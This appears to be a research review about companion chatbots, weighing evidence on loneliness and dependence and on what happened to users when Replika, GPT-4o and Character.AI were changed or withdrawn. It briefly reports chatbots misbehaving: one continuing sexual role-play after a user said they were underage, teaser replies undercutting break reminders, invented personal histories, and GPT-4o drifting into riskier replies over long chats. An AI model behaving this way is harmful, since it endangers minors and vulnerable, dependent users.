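Evidence from teenagers supports reverse causation more clearly. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice for *AI Technology panic*. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health, a result also noted in the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. The study covered AI in general rather than companion chatbots, and the researchers had collected their data by September 2023, when the journal received the paper. The review describes long-term evidence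 on adolescents as especially limited.

By contrast, Suh and colleagues found that loneliness at the start of their research had almost no correlation with problematic use 14 months later (0.03), although the two were correlated when measured at the same time (0.29). The study had only 114 people, so the true correlation over 14 months could plausibly be anywhere from −0.16 to 0.21. Loneliness may also lead people to try a companion chatbot without making them lose control of their use.

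| Study | What it can show about reverse causation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Adjusts for earlier well-being, but does not test whether it predicts later use | Unresolved |
| Hwang and colleagues | Does not measure loneliness | No test |
| Suh and colleagues | Compares earlier loneliness with later problematic use | No link found, in a small sample |
| Maples and colleagues | Questions users only once | No test |
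| Folk and Dunn | Tests both directions over four surveys | Loneliness predicted use on both measures; use predicted loneliness on one |
| Huang and colleagues | Tests both directions over two surveys | Poor mental health predicted dependence, but not the reverse |

Lonely people seem to seek out chatbots, but companion chatbots may still harm them. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm people who are severely lonely.

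## What happened when companions were limited, changed or withdrawn

Researchers find it hard to separate a chatbot's effects from people's reasons for using it when they rely on surveys. A sudden change to a product partly avoids this problem. When a company removes a feature, the timing does not depend on how any one user is feeling, so researchers can compare users before and after. They call such an event a natural experiment because it resembles an experiment, although nobody designed it as one.

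It falls short of a controlled experiment because everyone gets the change at once, leaving no randomly chosen group with the old version. Researchers also usually have only public posts to study, so what they observe is a mixture:

change in posts = change in how the same people feel + change in who posts + effects of other events

Suppose 20 contented and 5 unhappy people post on a forum each day. If an update prompts 20 more people to post, all of them already unhappy, the unhappy share of posters rises from 20% to 56% even though nobody feels worse. Comparisons with other forums or other years help account for the effects of other events, but not for the change in who posts.

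Distress after a loss is good evidence of attachment, but it doesn't show whether the attachment benefited the person, because people can miss harmful things as much as good ones.

### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexually inappropriate content. The company had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. It strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, and companions that had flirted with users now answered, "let's change the subject".

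*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts made on Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts with words suggesting mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

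The share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38%. It did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the time of year and a general dislike of updates are unlikely explanations. But the number of posts quadrupled, so the people posting had probably changed too. The software that sorted the posts was also imprecise. The researchers read 100 posts it had labelled as sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness, including 40 that linked it to the loss of the user's Replika.

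The same researchers surveyed 101 Replika users, who on average felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a close relative. The users were volunteers from Reddit and were probably unusually devoted.

To test cause and effect, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those randomly assigned to imagine that their companion had turned cold rated their mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. An option to restore the old companion reduced mourning after the cold update to 39. In another experiment, even a companion that understood language better after an update caused slightly more mourning than an unchanged one (21 compared with 14). Imagining a loss differs from living through one, but the results suggest that users may grieve over a change that engineers consider an improvement.

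Replika offered a similar way back. On 24 March it let people who had joined before February restore the earlier version, including erotic role-play.

### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. After protests under the hashtag #keep4o, it brought the model back within days as an option for paying users. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

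Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Demands for rights or a say in the decision were much more common in posts that described the change as forced or imposed (52%, compared with about 15% of other posts). That result rests on only 31 posts, but it suggests that some of the anger was about losing a choice.

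The posts came from 381 accounts, so the percentages describe the people in a campaign rather than ChatGPT's users in general. Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found complaints about inadequate replacements as well as lost relationships. The reaction extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who said the bond was gone and that they had cried all morning.

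When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, it presented the new model as more advanced and said it reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. It later said it had restored GPT-4o because some users needed more time to adapt and preferred its conversational style. When it announced the model's final retirement, it said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that was a share of all users, it understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because most people used the free version of ChatGPT, which didn't offer GPT-4o.

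The simulations and replayed transcripts support the safety argument, since GPT-4o was among the riskier models tested. Restoring it comforted attached users but also kept a riskier model available for another six months.

Many users called the newer models "cold" or "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint and found that empathy had not changed. Users may instead have missed a familiar style, or the feeling that they were still talking to the same companion.

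### Character.AI's ban and bankruptcy

In October 2025, under pressure from the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. The company first limited minors to two hours a day and then removed their access entirely (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Disrupted Companionship*). The ban took effect on 25 November.

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) report in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that some users called the ban "absolute hell". Others accepted the need for protection but wanted narrower restrictions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes one who argued that many teenagers used such apps for comfort and creativity, "not mainly for sexual content". Another suggested sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material.

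Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it told users that it hoped to sell the platform as a working service but would close it if no viable bid appeared. CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property.

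On 2 December, Character.ai announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its platform. The company valued the bid at more than $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer intends to keep the service running, with adults' accounts, characters and chat histories intact. The sale excludes minors' accounts and data.

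A court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of that month. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 42 state attorneys general tried to block a sale in November because of concerns about children's data. The attorneys general say the company holds chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. Harrison Dupré also reports that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, is behind the buyer.

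There is little evidence about where users go after losing a companion. Do and colleagues cite a study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023. These users often tried to recreate their companion on another service. Lai found few #keep4o posts about moving elsewhere, perhaps because users saw GPT-4o itself as the companion. Zhang and colleagues found that some Character.AI users had given up chatbots by the second survey, but all the users they followed were adults, so the ban did not affect them. There seem to be only anecdotes about the teenagers it did affect, including reports that some still get access.

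### The case that abrupt limits do harm

The broadest evidence comes from Do and colleagues, who listed 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or ended people's companions. Safety or legal pressure contributed to 15 of these, and commercial or organisational problems to 11. For 19 of the events, they analysed a total of about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it.

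They also collected posts from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends. In simplified form, their model was

y = α + βt + λx + θD + ψDt

Here y measures how common expressions of a feeling such as anxiety are, t is the number of days since the change (negative before it), and x is the same measure in the comparison forums. D is 0 before the change and 1 from that day on, θ is the immediate jump, and ψ is the change in the daily trend.

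After an average event, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10%, of stress by 6% and of suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before the event, about 1.1% would afterwards. The 11.5% estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 1% fall in the odds to a 25% rise.

Events that removed something important to the relationship, such as a model or romantic role-play, had worse immediate effects than other events. The change in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% higher. When companies offered no practical help, such as a way to export chats or keep using an old model, the change in the odds of loneliness was 49% higher than when they did. This gap then narrowed by almost 4% a day. At that rate, it would close in about ten days.

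These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical product change, because the researchers included an event only if users had reacted badly to it or a companion had disappeared completely. The classifiers may also have misclassified grief about a companion's "death" as suicidal feelings. The study found no clear sign that changes affecting minors or people with health problems were worse, but it included few such changes. Posts from a general forum are also a poor measure of how banned teenagers felt.

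The way a companion is ended may matter as much to users as the loss itself. Poonsiriwong and colleagues analysed users' posts and found that people who thought a change was reversible could get stuck trying to fix their companion, while those who chose to leave seemed to find more closure. The researchers propose companions with a planned lifespan and a proper farewell, but have not shown that these would reduce grief. An experiment cited by Do and colleagues found that advance warning made the end of an AI interaction easier, especially for more attached users. In their own data, poor communication did not predict a worse immediate reaction, but it was followed by a worse trend in depression.

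The strongest contrary evidence comes from a planned break in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for one day or two weeks and blocked their access to more than 30 services. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, about the difference between the 50th and 46th percentiles. They also met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

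Two weeks after the break ended, the groups' loneliness differed by 0.16 standard deviations. This result is less reliable because only 66% of the one-day group answered the survey at that point, compared with 76% of the two-week group. The break did not significantly change participants' emotional state.

The participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and all had agreed to stop in exchange for $40 a week. Someone who couldn't bear to lose a companion would probably have refused. The experiment therefore shows that a voluntary, temporary break can help ordinary users, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of taking away someone's main confidant without warning.

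A ban might still be worth the distress it causes if it prevents even a few deaths. Forum posts can show that distress, but not the crises a ban prevented. A company can reduce the distress by giving notice, letting users keep their chats and directing them to human help. When Embodied ran out of money and closed the service behind Moxie, a companion robot for children, it released software intended to keep the robot's basic functions working.

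### Which protective measures work?

Less drastic measures work in different ways, and few have had a proper test.

Session limits such as Bing's turn caps and XiaoIce's timeout shortened conversations, but Microsoft published little evidence of their effects. Character.AI's two-hour daily limit was a brief step towards the ban, so it is weak evidence of how a lasting limit would work. Limits can frustrate people who are using a chatbot to get through a bad night.

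Break reminders let the user decide whether to stop. OpenAI's figures on teenagers who stopped after a reminder lack a comparison group, so the effect of reminders is still unknown. A chatbot can also undermine a reminder with a teaser like the one in the goodbye experiments, so a company should probably change such replies before it adds reminders.

Most users already know that the chatbot is a machine, so reminders give them no new information. One man quoted by Poonsiriwong and colleagues left a role-play companion because he was neglecting his family, and felt broken afterwards. "I know she was just lines of code," he wrote. As in the goodbye experiments, knowing this was not enough protection. A reminder may be more useful when a chatbot has claimed to be conscious, but it would be better to prevent the claim. In Chen's tests, a simple instruction prevented most invented personal histories.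 It is not known whether reminders hurt isolated people by stressing that their only confidant isn't real.

Age checks can keep children out only if they are hard to evade. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes Character.AI's enforcement as weak and notes that it was easy to sign up with a false age. Chatbots also need to act on a user's age once they know it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* includes a user's account of a chatbot that continued sexual role-play after the user said they were underage. Stricter checks raise privacy concerns, because adults may have to identify themselves to use an intimate service.

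Apple will require companion apps that offer romantic or sexual interactions to carry an 18+ rating by 12 January 2027, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026). This could help parents who use Apple's controls, but users can get round it through websites. When the companion app SpicyChat disappeared from the App Store, its iPhone users had to move to the web version.

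Crisis referral is meant to connect a user with people who can help. Companies can make chatbots refer users more reliably, as OpenAI says it has, but the number of referrals does not show how many users called. A good test would follow people after a referral and ask whether they contacted anyone. OpenAI cites many referrals in the Raine case, but they did not prevent Adam's death. Since September 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to switch sensitive conversations to a different model. That may produce safer replies, but some users complained that it interrupted an established conversation just when they were upset.

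### Legal duties on long use

California, New York and China have all written rules about long conversations.

| Law | Main duty on long use | Users covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | At least every three hours, remind users to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Those the operator knows are minors | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's AI companion law | At the start and at least every three hours, tell users they are not communicating with a human | All users | In force since 5 November 2025 |
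| China's rules on human-like AI services | Remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use (December 2025 draft) | All users | Final rules in force since 15 July 2026 |

Both American laws also require a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 California will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The Chinese draft went further than these laws on how companion use ends, with rules against obstructing users who wanted to leave and a requirement to give notice before withdrawing functions.

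Three hours of conversation is 360 to 720 turns at the pace of XiaoIce's longest text chats, but GPT-4o's replies to the fictional user Lee had become clearly riskier after 50 turns. By OpenAI's figures, very few teenagers use ChatGPT for three hours without stopping, so most would never see the reminder. It would also miss someone who talks to a companion for 20 minutes every night, however dependent they become. Because the reminder leaves the context intact, a user who returns after a break can continue the same delusional spiral.

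Researchers could study the closures that followed the Chinese rules to find out whether notice and practical help make a difference, but they would need to question users directly and not rely only on what people post.
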